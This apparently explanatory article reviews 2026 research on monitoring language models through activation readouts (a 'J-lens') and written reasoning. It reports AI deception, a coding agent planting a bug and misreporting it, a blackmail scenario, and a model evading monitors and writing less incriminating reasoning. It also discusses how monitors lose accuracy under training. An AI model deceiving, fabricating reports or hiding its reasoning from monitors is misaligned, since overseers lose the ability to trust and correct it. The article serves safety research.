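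Even a fairly accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when its target is rare. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested eight models that deny having a hidden goal. An activation oracle, a probe and the models' own self-reports each caught around 40% of the lies when set to flag no more than 2% of honest answers. Suppose a monitor with those rates checked the 94,000 positions from the Opus 4.6 audits, and the 198 flagged positions were the true cases. It would catch about 79 of them and raise about 1,876 false alarms, so only one alarm in 25 would be correct. An alarm would be useless as proof of misconduct, but reviewers could still use the alarms to decide what to examine first, because they would find 40% of the cases by reading 2% of the positions.

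The J-lens produces too much output for people to read in full. At 25 words for each of 25 layers, a 10,000-token transcript yields 6.25 million words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore had an automated auditor use the lens to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. The auditor did about as well with the lens as with an autoencoder on four transcripts and worse on the other two. The autoencoder had an advantage because the researchers had used it to establish the correct answers.

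In one of the two weaker cases, a reward function rewarded even numbers, a user asked for an odd one, and the model answered 42. The auditor had to determine whether the model represented having achieved a hidden goal and whether it represented the exchange as a possible test. The readout contained "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". These words are relevant but don't show whether the model answered 42 to get the reward, so the auditor was right to call its evidence inconclusive.

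When a word like "deceive" appears in the lens output, it could come from the instructions rather than from a lie. Comparing matched prompts can remove some of this ambiguity. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) pairs customer records that entitle someone to a benefit with records that don't, and measures how much higher the lens scores "yes" than "no". It takes this measurement at the end of the customer's question and at the first word of the reply, under instructions to be honest or deceptive. If the lens scored "yes" higher at the question and "no" higher at the reply only under the deceptive instructions, that would be better evidence of a lie than the appearance of a word like "deceive".

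### Training what a model would say

If a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses to speak, training it to say something different in a situation should also change how it acts there, even if nobody asks it to speak. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

Researchers took 10,000 tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 had partly completed and, where each one broke off, inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" When the model answered, its context included principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained the model to produce the same answers without the principles. They trained it only on these reflections, not on examples of better behaviour in the tasks.

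One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. The model had to write a progress report, which another model graded from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). The other test used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks. Nobody asked the model to reflect in either test.

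After the training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more prominent in the readouts. To see whether they mattered, the researchers ablated the vectors for the ethics-related words that had increased most, 176 on the fabrication test and 63 on the deception test:

| | Fabrication | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original model, words ablated | 0.25 | 0.48 |
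| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained model, words ablated | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the fabrication test, the ablation removed nearly all the improvement from training but had no effect on the original model. This is good evidence that the training worked mostly through these verbalizable representations.

On the deception test, the reversal was only partial, and probably smaller than it looks. Ablating the listed words raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also made the original model more deceptive. Training lowered the score by 0.33 without the ablation and by 0.25 with it, so by that comparison about three quarters of the benefit survived. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the remaining benefit came from J-space contents that were not on their list, or from changes that the lens doesn't capture.

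Nanda likes the technique but considers it weak evidence for the paper's main claims, since various theories of how language models work could have inspired it. That criticism seems right for the improvement in behaviour, but the ablation result on the fabrication test is more specific evidence, because it would not be expected if the model's silent reasoning were unrelated to what it might say.

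Training a model to talk about honesty can make "honest" appear in its readout, but on the deception test, most of the improvement in behaviour did not depend on the ablated words. A monitor should therefore not take reassuring words as proof of good intentions.

### When training changes the readout

A monitor can also become less accurate as a model continues to train. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that the accuracy of probes fitted to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, so anyone monitoring a model during training has to recalibrate them. The J-lens is easier to recalibrate because it needs no labelled examples. Nanda's team computed one for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour, using four prompts and eight processors, although they did not test it thoroughly.

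Monitoring is harder when training uses a monitor's readings as a target. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that such training can make the original monitor unreliable, while a newly fitted one can still recover the information. *No Space Like J-Space* presumes that enough selection pressure would push undesirable behaviour into automatic processing. Recomputing a lens would help if the verbalizable directions had moved, but not if the model no longer represented the behaviour in verbalizable form.

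Training can also change what a model appears to believe. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts how often words related to falsity appear in the J-lens readout when a model works with a false statement. In the original model, these words appeared more often than usual. In models trained to accept statements marked in the prompt, they appeared about as often for false statements as for true ones.

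These models may have come to treat the statements as true, in which case repeating them would not be lying. Or they may still have represented the statements as false, but no longer in a form that disposed them to say so. The lens measures only that disposition, so it can't be used to determine which explanation is right. A separate probe for truth could help if researchers trained it on other facts and checked that it still worked after the models' training.

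### Written reasoning in 2026

Reading activations would be less important if models reliably wrote down their important reasoning. In a July 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues called the chance to monitor written reasoning new and fragile. The paper had about forty authors (TNW, 2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Gizmodo).

Fourteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better able to control what it writes while reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed system card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

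*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card's definition of monitorability as the extent to which the written reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. A model could therefore write long, clear reasoning and still score poorly.

OpenAI was previously less worried about models' ability to follow instructions about the form of their written reasoning. It had measured this ability and concluded that it was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. The ability also declined when models reasoned for longer. Forkast reports that the measure rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra.

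In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, and OpenAI notes that most of its worrying findings come from tests of this kind. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the flags depended partly on Astra's written reasoning, some of the drop could reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour.

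OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, and infers that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But AISI's tests of Astra showed that the range of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning is growing. A J-lens could help most with these tasks, because there may be no written reasoning to read.

The J-lens and written reasoning can also each reveal what the other misses. In 71% of the unmodified runs of the blackmail scenario, Claude stated that it was being tested, so a monitor could detect this from the text alone. The lens could help in the other 29%. Written reasoning can record who intends to do what, which the lens does not. Nanda sees methods for reading activations as a complement and backup to monitoring written reasoning, which he does not expect to work forever.

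There is some evidence that models control their activations less well than their text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Across 40 concepts, Claude copied every sentence perfectly, but the concept reached the top five words in the readout at some point in nearly every trial. The experiment tested only one instruction, and Claude's training had presumably never rewarded it for keeping a concept out of its J-space.

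One disadvantage of the J-lens is that it requires access to the model's weights and activations, whereas anyone with a transcript can read the written reasoning if the developer shows it. Outside overseers of a closed model would have to rely on the developer to run the lens or let them run it. In its overview, OpenAI calls for auditing techniques that go beyond written reasoning but does not propose a particular one.

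Changes in architecture could weaken both kinds of monitoring. Forkast attributes part of Astra's lower legibility to recurrent depth, the repetition of layers that Huginn also uses. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about the risk that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. TNW quotes Pachocki as saying he wants to prevent "a race into unmonitorability".

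Nanda thinks methods like the J-lens could become even more useful for models that reason in vectors, but warns that extensive training to reason this way may move their representations away from directions that correspond to words. Developers could check for this during training by giving the model questions with known intermediate steps, then testing whether a newly computed lens still detects those steps and whether swapping them still changes the answer.
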